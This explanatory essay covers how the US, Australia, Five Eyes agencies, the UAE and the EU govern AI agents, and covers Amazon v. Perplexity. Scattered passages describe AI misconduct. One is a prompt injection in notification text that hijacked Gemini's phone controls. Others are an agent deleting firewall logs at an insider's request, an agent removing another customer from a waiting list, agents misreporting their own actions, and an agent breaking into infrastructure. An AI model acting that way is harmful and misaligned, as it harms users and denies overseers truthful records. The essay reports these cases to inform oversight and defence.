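The US Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees the chamber's cybersecurity, keeps a list of approved products. Staff may use Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise with Senate data. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the approval memo, in which the office explains that Copilot doesn't search drives, email or Teams chats on its own and receives Senate data only when a user puts it into a prompt.

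Under rules that the Senate sergeant at arms sent to staff in the spring, AI platforms in general "cannot independently access internal Senate drives", mail or other resources, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). "Cannot" might describe how the office has set up the tools, or it might be a prohibition. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio reads it as a ban on connecting outside systems to the Senate's. The office has not authorised agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. A Senate staffer told NPR that the advanced tools are being vetted for specific uses, with no date for a decision.

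Under these rules, a staffer can ask ChatGPT to summarise a constituent's letter after removing the personal details, but has to find the letter and paste in the text. The staffer therefore decides each time what the model sees. This protects strongly against hidden instructions, because a chatbot without access to the mail server can't leak what is on it. But copying and pasting 500 letters on the same bill would take the staffer an afternoon, and an agent could take over that work.

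Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that security is often a pretext, because large companies already use agents with sensitive customer data. He also objects that lawmakers are writing rules for technology that many of them have never used. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, a think tank, accepts that leaks are a significant risk but sees the same risk in ordinary tools such as Google documents. He thinks incentives matter more, because the sergeant at arms would be blamed if an approved tool caused a leak, which makes delay safer.

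The House of Representatives has a separate office that decides which AI tools to allow. According to a House staffer, it has approved tools from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for specified uses.

### Choosing an agent's tools one at a time

Australia lets its agencies use agents and gives them guidance on which tools to connect. The Digital Transformation Agency has added statements on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. One of these, AGT.7, covers tools. It suggests that agencies give agents only the tools they need, with clear permissions and execution limits, and connect them through approved interfaces such as APIs. It also suggests logging the code an agent runs, the data it retrieves from outside and the external services it calls.

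Under such a rule, an agent that checks the status of grant applications might get read access to one database and a limit of 100 lookups per session, with no way to send email. The agent can still do its task, so the office gives up less than it would under the Senate's approach. However, somebody has to justify each tool and revise the list when the task changes, which adds administrative work.

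The wording of AGT.7 is weak, however. Agencies "should" select tools that extend what their agents can do, which "may include" steps such as setting limits and keeping logs. An agency could therefore comply while imposing hardly any limits.

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, all from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published guidance that is also voluntary but much stricter. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. They also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Human designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions require approval, such as system resets, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. The agencies also recommend refusing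 access to any agent missing from a trusted registry.

The agencies pay particular attention to logs because an agent can destroy the evidence of its own misuse. In one scenario, a company gives an agent wide access so that it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person's approval before any log is deleted.

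The agencies say that, for now, containing risk and being able to reverse mistakes should come before efficiency. But it is hard to judge in advance what is "low-risk". Few people would have thought of a waiting list as a security matter, yet in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from one to complete its user's task, and then could not undo the removal.

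### The Emirates' control tower

The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to handle half of its federal services and operations within two years. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai, AI minister Omar Al Olama said every federal agent must connect to a central "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. AI systems and people continuously audit these logs to check that agents stay within their authority.

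The UAE government's first agents work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. Ministries will be able to build more on a shared platform, FedAI, which Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Google Cloud and 13 other partners had joined by late November (Faisal, 2026, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*).

Logging reduces an agent's usefulness only slightly, because the agent doesn't have to wait for anyone. Limits on where agents may work are more restrictive. Al Olama said that the government had assessed all its services and ruled out using agents in about 30% of them because it considered the risk of a mistake too high. Another "red line" is any decision that affects a person's livelihood. That line may be hard to apply to tax auditing, since a wrong assessment could close a small business. A lot depends on whether the agent only picks files for a human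 auditor or decides the outcome itself. The six cyber agencies would probably not call tax auditing low-risk in either case.

Al Olama says the tower handles recording and auditing, but it is unclear whether it can also stop an action before it happens. If it can't, an auditor may find a wrong payment only after the money has gone. McMullen argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that the system should check each action against a mandate that names the task, the limits and an end date, and that officials should be able to withdraw the mandate everywhere at once. McMullen runs a company that sells such controls, but the cyber agencies, which have no commercial interest in them, also recommend checking authorisation at every request.

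The reasoning logs may also be unreliable. The agencies warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their own actions, and advise comparing what an agent reports with independent system logs. They add that agents can work faster than people can monitor them and often produce long, repetitive logs, which is presumably why the Emirates use AI systems as auditors alongside people.

### How an office would find out about a breach

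| Design | Control point | What the office gives up | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese notices | Device, work network | OpenClaw, or quick access to it | Staff report it, or a security check finds it |
| US Senate rules | Agent operator, and the Senate's own drives and mail | Agents that work through files and email | A colleague reports it, or traces remain in a document |
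| Australia's AGT.7 | Agent operator | Tools the task doesn't need | The agency reads its own logs |
| Five Eyes guidance | Agent operator, network, receiving service | Speed, and all sensitive tasks | Alerts, and logs the agent can't alter |
| UAE control tower | Agent operator, through a shared log | Agents in about 30% of services | The central audit flags it |

Most of the available evidence on how staff use AI comes from the US Congress and concerns chatbots more than agents. Most of the congressional staffers who spoke to *The Washington Post* did not know their chamber's AI rules, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, and enforcement depends on staff policing themselves or reporting colleagues. One staffer had given Claude years of text messages and all their phone contacts to build a database of reporters. That office also uses Claude to run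 its communications budget, which is closer to an agent's work than to a chatbot's.

A summary attached to a defence bill amendment from Representative Anna Paulina Luna was made public with the words "Claude responded" accidentally left in. The House has approved Claude, so this was not necessarily a breach. But Luna also said that many staff use Grok, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) does not list among the chatbots cleared for official work.

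Senator Moreno has spoken publicly about an "AI staffer" called Albert that does research for the office. Moreno's office did not answer when NPR asked what Albert runs on and whether it complies with the rules. Albert could be an approved chatbot under another name.

There are no public figures on how many copies of OpenClaw the Chinese offices found or removed. Where the ban on personal phones applies, it covers only those on the work network, so an employee can get around it by switching to mobile data. Someone could also run OpenClaw on a home computer and send it office documents through a chat app. The office's security check would find nothing installed, and only an ordinary message would be visible on the network.

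Australia and the Emirates have not published compliance figures either. The Emirates' tower also has no record of agents that nobody connects to it. An agency's logs of its own agents don't cover anyone else's. For example, Services Australia learned from OpenAI only in September 2026 that one of the company's agents had broken into infrastructure behind a statistics portal in June.

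## Amazon v. Perplexity and whose permission an agent needs

A government office can tell its staff which agents to keep off its machines, but an online shop has no such power over its customers, who use their own computers and accounts. Suppose a customer gives an agent their shop login and asks it to buy batteries, but nobody asks the shop. Can the shop refuse the agent even though the customer has agreed?

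China's industry ministry has given developers of phone apps a right to refuse agents access. In the United States, the question of whose permission an agent needs came up in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop for its user. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Perplexity had probably not broken the federal hacking law. The ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in, and the court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough.

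### The hacking law and the earlier cases

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking. It sets criminal penalties and also lets the victims of a break-in sue. Since 1996 it has covered any "protected computer", a term that includes machines used in interstate commerce and so takes in practically every shop on the web. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company in Amazon's position has to prove that the defendant:

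1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. did so without authorisation or went beyond it,
3. obtained information that way,
4. took the information from a protected computer, and
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

Earlier disputes were mostly about authorisation. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook on behalf of its users after Facebook told the company to stop. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the law more narrowly. It held that people who may use a computer exceed their authorisation if they open files or folders that are off limits, but not if they look up permitted information for a bad reason. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that using software to copy public web pages is not access "without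 authorization".

An Amazon account is behind a password, so *hiQ* did not help Perplexity much. *Power Ventures* was the closest precedent, and it favoured Amazon.

### The suit and the injunction

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can search a shop and place orders. Before Comet's release, Amazon said that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, and it repeated this to Perplexity after the Assistant began shopping there.

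Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so let Amazon block it. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

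In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent and putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that the Assistant made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Perplexity replied that passwords stay on the user's device and never reach its servers (Insurance Journal, 2025). It said Amazon's real complaint was that AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site.

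On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is ongoing. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), and relied on *Power Ventures*. Under that reasoning, the customers' permission did not matter because Amazon had refused its own. The order required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected there. The Ninth Circuit then suspended the order until it could decide Perplexity's appeal.

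At the June hearing, one appeals judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the ban under a law passed decades before such tools existed (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

### Why the court said the user accessed Amazon

The panel vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, and its decision depended on how the Assistant works. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls the decision the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

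When the user asks for batteries, the Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers. The servers return an instruction, such as to click the search box. The browser carries this out, Amazon sends the next page to the user's computer, and the Assistant takes another screenshot. Perplexity's servers therefore receive images of the Amazon pages and direct each next step, but they exchange data only with the user's computer, not with Amazon.

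Amazon argued that these instructions made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. Perplexity compared the Assistant to ordinary browser features such as filling in a saved address, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes." Following *Van Buren*, the panel then read "access" to mean entering a computer system. Only the user's browser had entered Amazon's system, so the user had accessed it with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly.

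The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If the Assistant's visits counted as hacking by Perplexity, customers who switched the Assistant on might be guilty of aiding it. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalise shopping with an AI browser.

The reasoning is less convincing for the California law, which covers "causing to be accessed" as well as accessing, and defines access as causing input to a computer or causing it to process data. A server that picks each click arguably causes the input. The panel answered that the law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user. McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but points out that the California law is the broader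 of the two laws.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges thought that customers who got a worse shopping experience would blame the Assistant they had chosen, and they found the evidence of cybersecurity risk limited. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

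The panel found that Perplexity didn't access Amazon, so it didn't need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised to. *Power Ventures* therefore still stands. If a court finds in another case that the AI company did access the site, the site's refusal may well outweigh the customer's permission, as it did in March.

### Agents that run in the provider's cloud

Many agent providers run a browser on their own servers, sign in with the customer's password and contact the shop directly rather than through the customer's computer. Part of the August reasoning would still apply, since the agent is still a tool and the customer still asked for the purchase. But "whoever" includes companies, and a company whose own machines connect to the shop looks much more like Power Ventures. Cooley's lawyers conclude that such agents carry a greater legal risk.

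Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, draws a comparison with *Cablevision* that could help cloud providers. In that case, a company recorded television programmes for its customers as an online service, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. A judge could say the same of someone who tells a cloud agent to buy batteries. But *Cablevision* was a copyright case, and the question under the CFAA is who entered a computer, which is harder to separate from whose machine made the connection.

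Meta's agent Muse, launched on 8 September 2026, may provide the test. Within a week it was the top free app in Apple's US store. It runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. If that machine is in a Meta data centre, as seems likely for a phone app, the August ruling protects Meta less than it protected Perplexity.

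It is a bit odd that the same purchase could be lawful if made from a laptop and unlawful if made from a data centre. The shop bears roughly the same risk in both cases, and the AI company can see the same order history. A company could also move the final connection to the customer's computer just to avoid liability. The distinction at least gives developers something to check before release, and Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) advises them to consider it during design.

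### Agents with more autonomy

The Assistant depended on directions from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers. The panel left open whether the result would change if the developer had more control over its agent or if other facts were different. Giving an agent more autonomy reduces the user's part in each decision without necessarily increasing the developer's. This leaves a gap in the argument, common among lawyers, that autonomy could also make the developer liable.

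For example, a customer might tell an agent to keep the house stocked with batteries, and the agent might place an order three months later while the customer is asleep. The developer did not choose the shop or the moment, and the customer has probably forgotten the instruction. The CFAA requires a person to have accessed the computer intentionally, and the agent isn't a person, so the law might not apply to anyone.

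A court could avoid this by treating the standing instruction as the customer's intention. That seems fair for batteries, but less fair if the agent signs in to a shop the customer never mentioned.

### Contract claims and the fight since August

The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant under tort law, which covers wrongs such as interfering with someone else's property. In a footnote, it said Amazon could still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

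A platform can win substantial remedies on a contract claim. After hiQ won the appeal on the hacking law, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

A shop's terms, however, bind only the people who accept them, who are mainly its customers. Amazon could close the account of a customer who uses an agent, or sue them, but few shops want to sue their customers. Goldman also worries that people would have to read every site's terms to know whether their browser is allowed there. But Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support a refusal as clear as Amazon's.

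On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, in a petition calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The case then continued before the lower court.

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers' activity contradicted. If Amazon can prove that those servers contacted its store directly, the August ruling loses its main factual basis.

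At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee who tests the Assistant in Amazon's store is also a user, so Perplexity can't easily argue that someone else accessed the store. The judge has since dismissed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling concerned a browser on the user's own computer, so it may not protect Perplexity if the mobile version connects to Amazon differently.

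Meanwhile, Amazon has gone back to blocking agents itself. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported that on 20 September, people who had sent Muse to shop there began to see a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself, but it recognised the agent anyway. A shop with enough engineers can therefore refuse an agent without going to court, although the developer may find a way around the block, as Perplexity allegedly did in a day. A small shop would find it much harder to block agents.

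### Security and competition

Amazon says it can't manage the security of customers' accounts without knowing when software is using them. Chinese banks made a similar complaint about the Doubao phone. Amazon also objects that Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta replies that passwords are kept in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them, and that the agent asks for confirmation before sensitive actions.

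In a proposed class action filed in late November, two users allege that Perplexity's Comet browser records the address of every page they visit, even after they turn tracking off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. The claim is unproven, and it concerns Perplexity's duties to its users rather than to Amazon. But if it is true, Comet users who thought they had opted out were sharing visits to their bank's website and searches about their health.

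The case for letting agents into websites is mainly about competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Firefox maker Mozilla and others told the appeals court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that letting websites control the tools people use to visit them would undermine competition. A shop that can choose its visitors' software can keep out a tool that compares prices or skips advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in its own filing, described in its *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon's interpretation would also discourage journalists and researchers from collecting information from websites.

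Amazon has its own shopping agents to promote, including Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me, which orders from other companies' shops. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which normally needs a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. Amazon wants other companies' agents to wait for its consent, yet Buy for Me can order from shops that have never replied, because it only lets brands opt out. ByteDance took the same approach with its Doubao assistant.

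Amazon has little to lose from blocking agents for now, because shoppers mostly use them to research products, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). If shoppers start letting agents buy for them, the agents could order from other shops, and Amazon would lose sales and advertising revenue.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would address part of the security concern, and Amazon says that Buy for Me already identifies itself. But a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it, so developers have a reason to hide their agents while shops refuse all of them. The requirement would be easier to accept if shops had to give a security reason for each refusal, but somebody would then have to judge those reasons.

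### Executive Order 14409 and computer crime

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, is dated 2 June 2026, two months before the ruling. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing the CFAA, the hacking law at issue in the case, along with the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud and any other federal criminal statute that applies when somebody "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The priority also covers people who use AI during such a break-in to commit another crime.

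The section explicitly covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that somebody then uses for "a criminal or unlawful purpose". Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that the order creates no new offences. Using an agent to enter a payroll system with a stolen password was already illegal, but such cases are now a higher priority.

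The order therefore applies only as far as the courts extend existing laws. Like the Ninth Circuit, it treats AI as something a person uses, so the obvious suspect is the person who sent the agent. Ordinary shoppers probably face little risk of prosecution, because the August panel was reluctant to make them criminals and *Van Buren* makes it hard to prosecute someone just for breaking a website's terms. Prosecutors would have more trouble if an agent broke into a system nobody had told it to enter, because they would still need to find a person who intended the access.

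## EU measures to open Android to rival AI assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted binding measures that require Google to give other companies' AI assistants the same access to Android phones as its own assistant, Gemini. That access includes opening other apps and tapping through them, as the Doubao assistant did in China. Google has until August 2027 to comply and has gone to court to overturn the decision.

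### What a gatekeeper owes its rivals

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law for gatekeepers, the very large platforms that many businesses depend on to reach consumers. The Commission designated Android and seven other Google services in September 2023. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies free and effective interoperability, meaning that their products can use the phone's hardware and software features as the gatekeeper's own products do. The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system if it can justify them. A company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its annual global revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. The Commission can also specify in advance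 what a gatekeeper has to build, and it chose to do so for Android. Such a decision carries no fine.

### The eleven features

The Commission opened the proceedings on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April. It argued that Gemini had deep access to Android while rivals had very little, and that about 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. Its announcement of the final decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), describes the aim as "equal access to features on Google's Android devices."

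The decision covers 11 features in four groups, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains one by one.

| Group | What Google's assistant can do now | What a rival would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Start when the user says "Hey Google", even with the screen off, or holds down the home button | Its own wake word, on phones that have the necessary chip, and the same use of the home button |
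| Context | Search data that apps store on the phone, follow the screen and sensors, and make suggestions unasked | The same data and sensors, if the user consents, and a place on the screen for its own suggestions |
| Actions | Use functions that apps offer to assistants, operate apps in the background and change phone settings | The same abilities, including functions in eight Google apps such as Gmail and Maps |
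| Resources | Run in the background and use AI models stored on the phone | Equal performance from Google's on-device models, the right to install its own, and the same rules on background running |

The context features let an assistant help before the user asks. In one of the Commission's examples, a user's partner texts to ask for a flight number, and the assistant finds it in the user's email and suggests it as a reply.

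The third group most affects what an agent can do, and it includes both methods that Chinese companies have fought over. With structured integration, the assistant calls set functions that an app's developer offers, such as "send a message". A certified rival could draft emails in Gmail, add events to the calendar, read and send text messages and place phone calls, according to The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026). With screen automation, the assistant works "by imitating user behaviour in a separate virtual window", in the Commission's words. It could open a supermarket's app, find each item on a shopping list and order it while the user reads the news. Google currently reserves Android's version, Computer Control, for its own services.

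Google must provide all this for free, including on Android phones that other companies make, and may not make it hard to find or use in the settings. It must comply by the release of Android 18, or by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

If Google adds a new function to any of the 11 features, rivals must also get it at the same time as Google's own services. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a critical briefing from a network of think tanks, had objected in April that the Commission was planning for today's conversational assistants and had no way to revise their access as they became agents that act without continuous oversight. The objection still partly holds, because the equal-treatment rule bases other agents' access on what Google decides for Gemini.

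### Google's security objection

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the decision "threatens device security by granting external apps sensitive and powerful device permissions." He argued that phone makers vet assistants today and that the order removes this safeguard. Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026) reported that Google also maintains Android is already open and interoperable. In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) warned that wake words could lead to accidental or unauthorised recording, and that the rules on data and app control created further risks. Apple has its own interest in the matter, since the Commission has imposed a similar decision on the iPhone's operating system.

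The best evidence for the objection is an attack on Gemini. Researchers at the security firm SafeBreach used a prompt injection in the text of a notification to hijack the part of Gemini that controls phone functions, without putting a malicious app on the phone. Google had fixed the problem on its own servers by November 2025. Under the order, rival assistants will read notifications too. The attack shows that this access is dangerous, but keeping rivals out wouldn't have protected anyone from it, because it targeted Google's own assistant. With more assistants, more companies will have to find and fix such flaws, some with far fewer security engineers than Google.

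The Commission replies that the measures contain "robust safeguards" and that EU privacy and product-security law still applies. Most of the safeguards specific to assistants were added after the April draft, which barred Google from restricting who could benefit from the measures and allowed only a limited verification process, run by neutral third parties. After the consultation, the Commission classed five features as restricted: screen automation, structured integration, control of system settings, central access to app data, and the always-on processing behind unprompted suggestions.

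Google may require an assistant to have a certificate before it uses any of these five. The assessment may cover whether the assistant:

- asks the user again before a sensitive or irreversible action,
- limits accidental disclosure of data,
- meets basic standards of app security, and
- can withstand attacks that would override what the user wanted, such as prompt injection.

Gemini has to meet the same conditions. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May. Each applicant should get an answer within four weeks.

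The other six features, including the continuous feed from the microphone, camera and screen, need no certificate. An assistant may therefore need a certificate to turn off Bluetooth but not to listen through the microphone, although the user has to consent to both. Google can still require encryption and isolation from other software, and can ask the Commission to move a feature onto the restricted list if it shows good cause.

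Users can also waive the certificate requirement for a particular assistant on their own phone, and Google must not hide this option in the developer settings. A small company can therefore still reach customers if Google or another certifier rejects it. The waiver also weakens the protection, because a fraudster who can persuade someone to install a fake assistant can probably persuade them to waive the requirement too.

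Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access only if it has a consistent body of evidence that the assistant's practices can cause severe and immediate harm. That would presumably cover an assistant that steals passwords. It is less clear whether it would cover an honest company that is slow to repair a flaw nobody has exploited yet.

### Google as judge of its competitors

Lawyers who favour open access worry, by contrast, that Google keeps too much control. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, argues that the final decision gives back control that the draft had taken from Google. The five restricted features are nearly all of those that let an assistant see and act, so a rival without a certificate can't match Gemini in the functions that matter most. In its earlier decision on Apple, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper can't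 have discretion over which third parties benefit. But under the final decision on Android, Google writes the certification terms, certifies applicants and approves any independent certifiers.

The criteria are also vague. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but there is no agreed measure of this and no current assistant is fully immune to prompt injection, so a strict examiner could fail almost any applicant. The main check on Google is that a test strict enough to exclude its rivals ought to exclude Gemini too. The Hacker News also reports that Google must base its security measures on objective evidence that others can verify, and needs the Commission's approval to test for anything beyond the agreed conditions.

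The Hacker News interprets the measures as letting Google drop an independent certifier but not cancel that certifier's approval of an assistant, whereas Wolters Kluwer describes Google as in charge of revoking certificates. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to build a product that relies on this access.

Outsiders will also see less of how Google complies than they would have under the draft, which would have made public versions of its regular progress reports available throughout. Under the final decision, Google provides a public version of the last report on each feature, and of the others only if the Commission asks. Rivals may therefore not learn of a problem until the software ships.

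### The appeal

Google appealed on 29 September 2026 to the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, against both the Android decision and a companion decision on sharing search data. It asked the court to suspend only the search data decision while the case runs, according to CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order*. The Android deadlines therefore still apply.

The court had not published a timetable for ruling on the suspension by early November, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). The law firm expects Google to argue that system-level access exposes users to malware and data leaks. It says EU courts have so far declined to suspend any DMA requirement, and that a win for Google would help other gatekeepers resist similarly detailed orders. If the main case takes more than a year, Google may have to release the changes before it learns whether the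 order requiring them was lawful.

### Whether an app's developer keeps a say

A customer might want a rival assistant to check their balance in a bank's app. If the assistant uses structured integration, the bank keeps control, because the Commission limits this method to tasks "that the apps and the user have chosen to make available". Apps also keep control of the data they store on the phone for assistants to search.

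For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. According to The Hacker News, the measures include a way for an app to hide sensitive views from the assistant operating it, so the bank could conceal the page with the balance. The decision leaves Google to choose whether developers may also block automation in parts of an app. A bank that wants to keep assistants out of its payment pages altogether may therefore depend on a company that makes one of those assistants. A broad block would please developers and hamper Google's rivals, but it would presumably have to stop Gemini as well.

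If a developer does nothing, an assistant in the EU will be able to operate the developer's app as long as the user consents and either the assistant has a certificate or the user has waived that requirement. In China, by contrast, an agent may not force a call to an app until the developer agrees. Under the EU measures, only Google has to open functions in its own apps.

The measures bind Google rather than the companies whose apps run on Android. A food-delivery service doesn't have to accept orders from agents, and could still forbid agents in its terms or try to detect them, as Amazon does. The Commission expects developers to gain "more engagement and discoverability" from assistants. That may be true for a small taxi app that few people remember to open, but a large shop that sells advertising, as Amazon does, has less to gain.

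Competition law can also limit an app owner's right to refuse access. In October 2025 Meta banned rival general-purpose chatbots from the interface that businesses use to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp, which left Meta AI as the only such assistant on the service. The Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent to a ban. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said other, paying businesses would subsidise the free access (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). ChatGPT has since returned to WhatsApp (t3n, *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp*, 2026). Meta appealed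 in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and the investigation was still running in early November. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that regulators can more easily find an abuse when a dominant company withdraws access it has already given than when it refuses from the start. Regulators may therefore find it harder to open a dominant app that has never let agents in.

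## EU and UK law when an agent gains new tools

The Digital Markets Act determines whose assistants may use a phone's functions. An assistant's safety for a particular job falls mostly under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which is modelled on the EU's rules for toys, pressure vessels and medical devices. Under this approach, the maker assesses the product against a list of requirements before putting it on sale.

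An agent's tools may change after it is sold, unlike the parts of a pressure vessel. If the agent can search an online registry for tools while it works, next month it might use one that didn't exist when the maker assessed the agent. The company behind that tool may be in another country, have no contract with the agent's maker and not know that an agent is using it.

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its regulators faced a similar problem in November 2026. Meta launched its agent Muse in the UK with fewer tools than in the United States and said it wanted to add more.

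### Who has duties under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't define AI agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer for companies, the European Commission takes the view that the Act's definition of an AI system is wide enough to cover them. The duties that apply to a system then depend mainly on its intended purpose, the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

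The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that very similar software may or may not be high-risk. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide for developers, explains that the provider may be the company that built the agent and released it under its own name. A company that uses the agent under its own authority is normally a deployer. The firm that supplies the underlying model has separate duties, and meeting them doesn't make the agent compliant.

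A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, make it log events and design it so that people can oversee it. For most uses, including recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs.

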